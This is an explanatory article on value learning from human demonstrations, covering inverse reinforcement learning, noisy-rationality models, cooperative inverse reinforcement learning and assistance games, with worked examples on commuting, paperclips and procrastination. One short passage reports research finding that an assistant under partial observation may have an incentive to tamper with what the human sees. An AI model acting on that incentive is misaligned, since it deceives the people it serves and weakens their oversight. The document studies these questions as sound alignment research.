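# Learning human values from demonstrations, and the assumption that the demonstrator is rational and fully informed

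## What learning from demonstrations is, and what it assumes about the person

Learning from demonstrations is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) methods in which a system learns a skill, or estimates what somebody wants, from records of what people do. The person in the records is called the demonstrator, and the system is called the learner. Roboticists use these methods to teach driving and grasping. Since about 2014, some researchers have also proposed using them to give AI systems human values. The learner would infer what people care about from their behavior, so a developer would not have to write it down. The result depends on the assumptions built into the learner about the demonstrator, in particular that she chose sensibly, that she knew the relevant facts, and that the record contains whatever she was reacting to.

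### Why researchers turned to behaviour

People are bad at writing objectives down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh remarked that most people, when asked what they want from a self-driving car, say it should avoid collisions. But very cautious cars brake so often that passengers feel sick, and Sadigh had been stuck in San Francisco behind cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. People can barely put some of their other know-how into words at all. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grip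 a wet cup.

Ordinary supervised learning needs people to label examples for each task, but the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans note that any record of human behaviour could in principle inform a learner about preferences, including website logs, videos, history books and novels. They also explain why much of this material is hard to use. Unlike a log of clicks, a video doesn't separate what a person saw from what they did. In one of their examples, a pilot is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values is contested, but a developer who uses software that labels it as an action has already assumed that it does.

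The technique is older than the proposal to use it for values. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of recovering a goal from behaviour in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for solving it and named two uses: teaching skills to machines and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach to tasks such as driving, where a person weighs many considerations but would struggle to say how much each one counts. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace similar work in economics, on models that infer preferences from sequences of choices, back to the 1980s.

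According to Quanta Magazine, Russell made the connection to AI safety only in 2014, in conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Learning from human behaviour became one of three principles in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which Russell restates in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The principles are that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from these principles, give each human value its own component of the reward, and try to recover the weights a particular person gives them. They test the method in two simulations, one about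 firefighters and one about choosing a route.

### The vocabulary, on a drive to work

Suppose Ana drives to work every morning and can take either the bridge or the ring road. On a clear morning, the bridge takes 20 minutes and the ring road takes 30. One morning in five, an accident blocks the bridge, which then takes 60 minutes, and diverted traffic slows the ring road to 40. Ana hears the traffic report on the kitchen radio before she leaves. A recorder in the car stores the time, the car's position and every turn of the wheel, and a learner trains on the recordings.

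The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, including where the car is, what time it is, and whether the bridge is blocked. An *action* is something Ana can do in that state, such as turning on to the bridge. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ana's policy is to take the bridge when it is clear and the ring road when it is not. A *reward function* gives states and actions numerical scores that represent what she values. Ana's gives minus one point for every ten minutes of driving. *Partial observation* means seeing only some of the state. The recorder does not pick up the kitchen radio, so the learner's recordings are identical up to the junction, where Ana sometimes takes the bridge and sometimes the ring road.

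### Copying the action or inferring the aim

Behaviour cloning trains the learner to predict Ana's action in each recorded situation and then act on that prediction. Training usually adjusts the policy π to maximise the average of log π(a | o), where o is what the recorder stored and a is what Ana did. (Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on written answers, works in much the same way.) The method needs no theory of why Ana turned, and, as Rawat and Rust note, it does not assume that turning was optimal. It therefore copies her mistakes along with her skill. It is also dependable only in situations the recordings cover. *Physical AI* warns that a low error on recorded examples does not guarantee success once the learner's own actions determine which situations come next.

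Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour optimal or nearly optimal, and the learner can then plan with it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a junction, where a clone learns to turn right and an IRL algorithm looks for the features of the drive that explain the turn. If the city opens a tunnel, a clone of Ana has no recorded trip through it to copy, but a learner that has estimated what a minute is worth to her can compare the tunnel with the bridge. Rawat and Rust describe a large-scale application to Google Maps, which fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

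Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every IRL algorithm has to contain a model of how behaviour depends on reward, and that the true relationship between what people prefer and what they do is very complex. The earliest algorithms assumed that the demonstrator was an expert who behaved optimally. Under that assumption, a wrong turn by Ana has probability zero, so a single mistake is enough to rule out her real reward function.

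Later work therefore made the demonstrator *noisily rational*, choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward, under the reward function R, that she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to her. The number β measures how reliably she chooses, and *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) describes it as the confidence that she is acting optimally. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and β = 2, she picks the better one with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 0.88, and the worse one with probability about 0.12. If the options were 3 points apart, the probability of picking the worse one would fall to about 0.0025. So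 in this model she often makes mistakes that lose little reward and rarely makes ones that lose a lot, which is a reasonable first guess about people.

The formula turns IRL into a problem of inference. The learner starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability which that candidate gives to each recorded action (their product is the likelihood):

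P(R | recordings) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses about Ana. Either she cares only about travel time, or she likes the view from the ring road enough to make up for 20 minutes of driving. On a clear morning, the bridge is worth one point more than the ring road under the first hypothesis and one point less under the second. With β = 2 and even odds at the start, one recorded turn on to the bridge raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. These probabilities also measure the learner's uncertainty, which *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to choose the starting situation from which the next demonstration would be most informative. More data does not always identify the right hypothesis, since many reward functions can fit the same behaviour exactly.

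### When noise is really information

Ana takes the ring road on a morning when the bridge is blocked. The recording doesn't show the blockage, so a learner that began with even odds now gives probability 0.88 to the hypothesis that she likes the view. If the recording had shown the blockage, the odds would have stayed almost exactly even, because both hypotheses predict that she takes the ring road when the bridge is blocked.

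Over several months, the learner makes a different error. Ana takes the bridge four mornings out of five, so the learner soon correctly concludes that she cares about travel time, but it treats the ring-road mornings as mistakes. If it also estimates β, it gets about 1.4, the value at which someone who prefers the bridge by one point takes it four times in five. Ana has made no mistakes, so the learner underestimates her reliability. If it takes over the driving and corrects her supposed mistakes, it will drive onto the bridge when it is blocked.

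The formula is consistent with either story. Rawat and Rust explain that early Bayesian IRL treated the randomness in people's choices as error, while economists attribute it to facts that the person sees and the observer does not. In the economists' version, the demonstrator always picks the best action, but the value of each action includes an extra term that only she knows. If those terms follow the bell-shaped Gumbel distribution, the observer will see exactly the choice probabilities above, with β equal to one divided by the scale of the hidden terms. The two readings therefore give the same probabilities for a single choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the match extends to long sequences of choices for maximum causal entropy IRL, one of the standard methods. But the learner should respond differently in the two cases. If 12 per cent of her choices are slips, it should avoid repeating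 them, whereas if she was acting on something it couldn't see, those are the choices where it most needs to know what she knew.

### The assumption in three parts

The usual assumption that the demonstrator is rational and fully informed contains three separate claims, and they fail for different reasons.

One assumption is that the demonstrator chooses well given her beliefs. Noisy rationality relaxes this to allow random mistakes, but not habits that bias her choices in the same direction every time. Russell considers human irrationality one of the main obstacles to the proposal to learn values from behaviour. He told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that reconstructing people's underlying preferences could be very hard.

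Another assumption is that the demonstrator's beliefs are true and complete. Economists call much of this *rational expectations*, meaning that the probabilities she assigns to events match the actual ones. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption, and point out that methods that learn straight from recorded transitions, without modelling the environment, also rely on it implicitly. There is evidence against it even for highly practised people. They cite a study of professional tennis players, whose reward is easy to state because they want to win the game. The study attributed the players' poor choices of where to serve to distorted beliefs about their chances.

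The last assumption is that the learner sees everything the demonstrator acted on. Ana chooses perfectly and what she knows about the bridge is true, so this is the only assumption that fails in her case. It is also the only one behaviour cloning needs. A clone can faithfully reproduce the behaviour of a confused or misinformed person, but it cannot reproduce a response to something absent from its data. Standard IRL relies on all three assumptions.

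A demonstrator may know less than the learner assumes, or may know things the learner has no data on, and Steinhardt and Evans list both as ways to misread someone's values. Suppose Ana's radio is broken and the learner has the city's live traffic feed. It records her driving straight into the jam, and if it assumes she knew about the jam, it will infer that she doesn't mind the delay. To avoid this mistake, the learner has to model what she believed. That may be difficult, but it already has the fact she was missing, and once it infers that she wanted a quick journey, it can find her a faster route than she would have found herself. Now suppose the radio works and the learner has no traffic feed. A better model of how Ana thinks won't supply the traffic report, so the learner has to obtain the report or treat her turn as a sign that something is wrong with the bridge. Both problems can occur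 on the same morning, for example if Ana has heard only about the accident and the learner has data only on the roadworks.

### Seeing an action and setting it

The blocked bridge affects both which way Ana turns and how long her journey takes. A variable that influences both an action and its result is a *confounder*, and it makes the two correlate for reasons other than the effect of one on the other. In the recordings, the ring road takes 40 minutes on average and the bridge takes 20. But if somebody sent Ana the same way every morning, whatever the radio reported, she would average 32 minutes by the ring road and 28 by the bridge. Setting an action from outside is an *intervention*, written do(a). Ana's choice of the ring road is evidence that the bridge is blocked, but a choice made by a coin toss or a computer program is not. A learner that copies her frequencies, taking the ring road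 on one random morning in five, averages 28.8 minutes, compared with 24 for Ana and 28 for a driver who always takes the bridge.

Under Rawat and Rust's assumptions, the hidden terms in the economists' model can change how much Ana gains from an action, but they don't affect what happens next once the recorded state and the action are fixed. A blocked bridge does affect what happens next, so a learner that interprets noise as the economists do can still go wrong here.

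### Acting for oneself and acting for an audience

Ana drives to get to work, not to teach the recorder. Standard IRL assumes that every demonstrator is likewise just doing the task, but people who know they have an audience behave differently. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to move across a grid with three possible goals. Those in the "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and those in the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. On trials where the choice of path could reveal the goal early, the showing group took the more revealing path an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. In a second experiment, where some coloured tiles were safe and others lost them points, people who were showing wandered across several kinds of safe tile and looped back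 and forth where two kinds met.

A learner that assumes efficient movement has to treat such detours as noise. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that a standard IRL algorithm, which does not model teaching, recovered the reward function better from paths meant to teach than from efficient ones. A demonstrator can thus help the learner by departing from good choices as the formula defines them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a cooperative game between a person and a robot around this possibility.

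## The paperclip and staple game: a person teaches a robot her preferences

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer their game, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. Later papers often call games of this kind *assistance games*. A human demonstrator and a robot learner act in the same environment for the same reward. That reward depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only which values θ could have and how probable each one is.

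In each round, both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then earn R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions. The robot has to choose without seeing the score, because the score could reveal θ.

A robot can share a person's reward without acquiring her wants. With ordinary IRL, a robot could learn that people want coffee, as their behaviour suggests, especially in the morning. If it then adopted the reward function as its own, it would want coffee too. In CIRL, the robot's objective is fixed from the start: to maximise the human's reward. Evidence that she likes coffee therefore gives it a reason to bring her a cup. Russell makes the same point in BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, where he says that machines deciding on people's behalf have no preferences of their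 own.

The coffee example also shows what is wrong with learning by watching an expert. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot has stayed on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would stop to show these things, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL doesn't model this kind of teaching or asking. In CIRL, the human gets more reward when the robot understands her better, so both players have a reason to teach and learn, even though nobody has specified these as goals.

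### The game worked through

A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips, written (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The robot sees what she made and then makes (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0), which ends the game.

The robot's best reply depends only on its average estimate of θ, which we can call m. Ninety paperclips are worth 90m, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − m), and fifty of each are worth 50 whatever m is. So the robot should make paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and fifty of each in between.

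Suppose the human ignores the robot and makes whatever is immediately worth most to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this *demonstration by expert*. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. Her preferred item is worth 0.75 on average, so her two items are worth 1.5 on average. A robot that sees two paperclips learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its estimate of θ becomes 0.75, and it makes ninety paperclips, worth 67.5 on average. The averages are the same when she makes staples, so the expected total is 69.

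This strategy does badly when she hardly cares which item she gets. In Russell's slides, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), θ is 0.49, so two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1.00. An expert therefore makes two staples. The robot follows with ninety more staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes fifty of each and the total rises to 51, because she loses only 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

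The trick works even on a robot that expects an expert. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot sets its estimate to 0.5 and makes fifty of each. For θ below 0.5, the human should therefore compare 92(1 − θ), the total from staples, with 51, the total from one of each. They are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Her expected total is

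2 × ∫₀^(41/92) 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27

| How the human plays | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always two of the item she prefers | 69.00 |
| One of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | 69.27 |
| One of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |
| Two of the item she prefers, and the robot is told θ | 69.28 |

The average gain from teaching is small because only 11 per cent of the possible values of θ call for it. Within that range she gains 2.5 points on average, and the gain approaches 5 (51 against 46) as θ approaches 0.5. At exactly 0.5, her three moves are worth the same to her and the expert in the paper already makes one of each, so teaching adds nothing, but this single value doesn't affect the average. Teaching recovers about 98 per cent of the points lost to the robot's ignorance. However, a human who makes one of each across the whole middle third of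 θ's possible values does worse than one who never teaches.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that IRL is the robot's best response to an expert demonstrator, but that a human teaching a robot that uses IRL can sometimes do better by giving something other than an expert demonstration. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstration on purpose.

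### The same effect on a larger map

They also tested this in a simulated navigation task on a grid, where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the map. In the second half, the robot started at a random point and steered itself, using the reward function it had inferred with maximum-entropy IRL. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features of the map. The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights and tried two kinds of demonstration on each.

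The expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. In the example the paper illustrates, the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The instructive demonstrator chose a path τ to maximise

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) counts the features the path passes through, φ_θ is the count the robot would expect from someone with her true preferences, and η sets how much reward she will give up to make the two match. Her path visited both valuable areas. Instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its ignorance, the error in the inferred rewards, and the error in the behaviour they predicted (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for each). The demonstrator was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment measures what teaching can achieve but doesn't test whether people would teach this way.

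A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the person's behaviour to be. The robot lost the least reward when it expected something between random and optimal. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the person's path. If it expects optimal behaviour, many reward functions predict exactly the same path, so the person cannot show it which of them is hers.

### Why the robot can cope with not knowing θ

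Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. CIRL is easier because only θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. In each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ, such as "make one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92". This turns the game into a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, known as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The robot can therefore play optimally while keeping track of only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

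The robot is therefore uncertain only about the human's preferences, and it knows what they could be and that she knows them. Both of them fully observe the world, so if she does something odd, the robot only has to consider whether she prefers that outcome or made a mistake, not whether she has information it lacks. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops the assumption of full observation and gives each side private observations. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) notes that an assistant may then have an incentive to tamper with what the human sees.

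The reduced problem is still hard to solve, because with three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from in each round. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided searching all these rules by using the fact that the human is fully informed. For any plan the robot might follow, an algorithm can work out how she would act under each θ and discard all her other rules. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory.

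An optimal pair of strategies gives the best result two players could achieve if they agreed on everything beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow her strategy.

### People who make mistakes or do not teach

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced the perfectly rational human with a noisily rational one. Her choices follow the usual formula with reliability β, but Q now includes the effect of her action on the robot's beliefs, so she tends to teach. The robot expects this and interprets her actions accordingly. In one example, the robot believes she wants salad when she wants soup, and she does nothing for one turn. A robot running standard IRL learns too little from this, but one that expects teaching infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad.

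With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one she wants, the pair cooked the right meal this often:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human, standard IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Teaching human, robot that expects it | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

A moderately noisy teacher is thus more useful to the robot than a flawless expert, although at β = 1 neither approach works well. Malik and colleagues' method works with any model in which her choices depend on these Q-values, and they also tested mismatches between the model and the person. When the simulated human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, even if she was noisy. When she did not teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if she was rational and about 40 per cent if she was noisy. So CIRL can work even when she is quite irrational,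 but it depends heavily on her teaching. A pilot with real people, which Malik and colleagues describe as very preliminary, found some signs that people do teach a robot.

A designer may not know whether the person is teaching the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that mistaking a plain demonstrator for a teacher always gives worse results than mistaking a teacher for a plain demonstrator. This favours standard IRL, which assumes a plain demonstrator, as the cautious choice.

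Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this caution can lead the robot to build the wrong shape. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks and have already stacked two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and places a block at the side. A robot that expects an expert reasons that someone who wanted B would have done this half the time, so if its initial probability for A was b, its updated probability is 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she placed a block on top instead, that would be wrong for A and would convince the robot that she wanted B. Whenever b is below 1/3, no move gets her the shape she wants, however rational the robot takes her to be.

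A robot that expects the person to teach it avoids this problem. Someone who wanted B would do slightly better by starting on top, because that rules out A, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in one step in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the human's reward. The paperclip game isn't in that class, because making one of each usually reduces her reward a little. Lazarski and Fisac also argue that a robot of this kind gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. But in their example, a person who wants B and isn't teaching would put her first block at the side half the time, and the robot would then build A.

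The human and the robot also need to agree on what each action means. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red and a blue button for requesting red and blue objects. Using the blue button for blue objects is the obvious choice, but the reverse works equally well if both players expect it. Their model also assumes that the human can tell what the robot currently believes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead had a simulated human estimate the robot's beliefs from its actions. At β = 0.5, her choices were so random that the estimates never settled. At β = 10, she worked out the robot's beliefs faster than at β = 5, but the robot ended up less sure of her real preference. Li and colleagues say the likely reason is that highly rational humans produce fewer teaching actions.

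### People who are still finding out what they want

All these models assume the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers someone who is still learning what she likes. A bandit is a set of slot-machine arms that pay out at different unknown rates. In each round, she asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and she sees the payout. The robot sees only her requests.

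If she already knew the best arm and only occasionally made a mistake, the robot could pull whichever arm she had requested most often. But this strategy can fail permanently when she is still learning. Suppose the better of two arms gives no reward the first time she tries it. She goes back to requesting the other arm, the robot assumes she knows it is better and keeps pulling it, and she never gets the evidence that would change her mind.

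Chan and colleagues simulated five learning strategies on four arms over 50 rounds. For four of the strategies, a robot that assumed the person knew her preferences did worse than no robot. When she usually picked the arm that had given the best rewards so far, that assumption lowered the reward by 3.95 points, while a robot with the right model of her learning raised it by 2.13. In one version of the game, the trained robot first tried the arms for her so that she could find out what she liked, then watched her requests and acted on them.

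Good learners were not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss never settles on the best one, but the robot can tell from her next request whether she just won or lost. With help, she came within 0.3 points of the best unaided strategy. Chan and colleagues tested simple strategies, not real people, and found that the robot can also do harm if it has the wrong model of how a person learns. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), let the robot see the payouts and correct for a person's aversion to risk. Helping someone who knows what she wants but has the facts wrong is a separate problem.

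### Ten to the power of 400 possible goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its score. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, splits the job between a neural network, which predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and a search procedure, which uses those predictions to choose what to build.

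To train it, the researchers needed a model of the person. They recorded five people building houses and compared several models with what those people did. A model that approximated noisy rationality, the usual assumption, was the worst predictor. It had finished 96 per cent of a house after five minutes, when real people had finished 42 per cent. Behaviour cloning predicted individual actions far better but built too slowly. The researchers chose a combination of cloning and planning, which had finished 44 per cent after five minutes.

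In simulation, AssistanceZero cut the number of building actions the human model needed from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut it only to 241. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

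This is good evidence that assistance games can work at scale with people who are far from optimal. It doesn't test whether people know their own reward, because each participant had a transparent blueprint of the house on the screen.

### Whether there is a θ to learn

Outside the laboratory nobody knows a person's true utility function, and some critics doubt that one exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to approaches that treat preferences as the basis of human values, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the objection. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies a version of it to assistance games, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair of outcomes. If some pairs have no ranking,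 the function that the robot is trying to estimate does not exist. Spizzirri argues that the robot's uncertainty does not help, because the robot is uncertain only about which utility function the person has, not about whether she has one.

In the paperclip game, someone with θ = 0.5 is indifferent between 90 paperclips and 90 staples, so she would prefer 91 paperclips to 90 staples. If the choice were instead between mercy and equality, a person torn between them might be just as torn after one option improved slightly, and no value of θ would describe her.

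In his essay, Russell proposes designing machines that respond to human values "whatever they are". That is the right goal, but a robot in an assistance game can learn only values that some θ on its list describes. A more technical reply is to replace the single score with several and rule out an option only if another beats it on every score. Spizzirri accepts that this represents conflicting values better, but points out that the machine must eventually choose one action. It must then weight the scores, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time. Others suggest learning how people want such conflicts resolved. Spizzirri answers that those wishes are values too, and can conflict in the same way.

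People also have to make decisions without a ranking, so the demand for a decision is less damaging than it sounds. Someone who cannot rank two careers still takes one of them. Spizzirri also grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under human supervision, which covers recipes and Minecraft houses. For a machine with wider powers, the worry is how it would use a choice she made without ranking the options. The robot in the paperclip game would treat that choice as a measurement of her values and act on it at up to 45 times the scale. A robot serving several people must also combine what they want, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) shows that an impossibility theorem from voting theory applies to that problem too.

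## The closed café and the late paper: demonstrators with wrong beliefs or inconsistent choices

The person in the paperclip game knew her own preferences and could see everything that affected the outcome. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who lacks a relevant fact. She walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee, so it concludes that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

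Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that she wants coffee and that she wants a walk. Someone who wants coffee and knows the café is closed sets out anyway with probability 0.05. Someone who wants coffee and doesn't know sets out with probability 0.9. Someone who wants a walk goes this way with probability 0.5, whatever she knows about the café. If the learner takes her knowledge for granted, Bayes' rule gives

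P(coffee | trip) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

If it instead gives probability 0.8 to her not knowing, someone who wants coffee sets out with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, and

P(coffee | trip) = 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.5) ≈ 0.59

The learner now favours coffee, although it has seen the same trip. It does so once the probability that she didn't know exceeds about 0.53, and it has to get that probability from something other than the trip.

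Her beliefs also change with experience. Suppose she makes the same trip at the same hour the next day. If she came for coffee yesterday, she found the door locked, so today she knows the café is closed at that hour. A learner that accounts for this lowers the probability that she wants coffee to about 0.13, whereas one that treats her ignorance as permanent raises it to 0.72.

Her reaction to the locked door is also informative, since someone who turns round at once probably didn't come for the walk. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants watched an agent look for keys hidden in boxes and inferred its beliefs. Like the café visitor, the agent in many of the 18 scenarios had a false belief and changed its plan after, for example, opening an empty box.

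Some apparent mistakes have more than one possible explanation. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each possibility implies something different about his preferences. Another person keeps forgetting her passwords, and a learner might infer that she intends to keep resetting them. Standard models of limited knowledge don't cover her case well, because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

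People also overlook things in plain view. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a toy driving world in which a driver loses ten points for hitting a traffic cone. An observer could explain a bad route by assuming the driver gets an extra reward for driving on the ice between cones, which is like assuming the café visitor wanted a walk. The observer could instead infer which objects the driver failed to take into account.

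### The paper finished on the last day

A person can have all the facts and still mislead the learner. In Steinhardt and Evans's main example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can relax or work, and working loses her one point. Finishing the task earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. The learner knows the penalty for working and has to infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

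A fully rational Alice would never do this. If R is worth more than the work, she should do the task on the first day, because waiting only makes her worse off. If R is worth less, she should never do it.

People do behave like Alice, and one common explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate this with money. With k = 1, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 today) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey usually discount value by the same proportion for every period of delay, which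 can't produce such a reversal.

Suppose Alice has k = 1 and R = 2.6, and the reward arrives the day after the work. These numbers are invented and leave out the tiny penalty for delay. Working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37, because waiting a day shrinks the effort more than the reward.

| When Alice does the work | Today | Tomorrow | In two days | In three days |
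|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to her today | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

So she decides to do it tomorrow. The next day she faces the same table and decides the same thing, even though the task is worth 2.6 times the effort to her throughout. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and 0.30 is better than nothing, so she does the work.

Steinhardt and Evans gave Alice's choices to two learners. The "Optimal" learner modeled her as choosing optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. This is reasonable under the model's assumptions, because someone who doesn't care about the task will reliably wait for six days, while someone who chooses by tossing a coin will do so only one time in 64. An assistant that acted on this estimate might have removed the paper from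 her calendar.

When Alice then does the task, that explanation no longer fits. A reliable person who didn't care would never have started, and one who did care would have started on the first day. The remaining explanation is that her choices are noisy. If Alice chose by tossing a coin, the probability of her nine choices would be 1 in 512 whatever R is, so they would carry no information about R. The learner's estimate of R therefore returns to roughly where it was before it had seen any of her choices. After nine days, its main conclusion is that Alice is erratic, which is also wrong.

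The "Possibly Discounting" learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength as well as noise. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring, because from the start it included the possibility that she was putting off something she valued. Steinhardt and Evans add that the gap between the two learners would grow with a longer deadline.

### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

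Evans and colleagues had built a learner that treats both kinds of mistake as unknowns. It describes a person by her beliefs b, her utilities U, her type Y, her discount rate k and her reliability α (the β of earlier sections). It then applies Bayes' rule to all five at once:

P(b, U, Y, k, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | b, U, Y, k, α) × P(b, U, Y, k, α)

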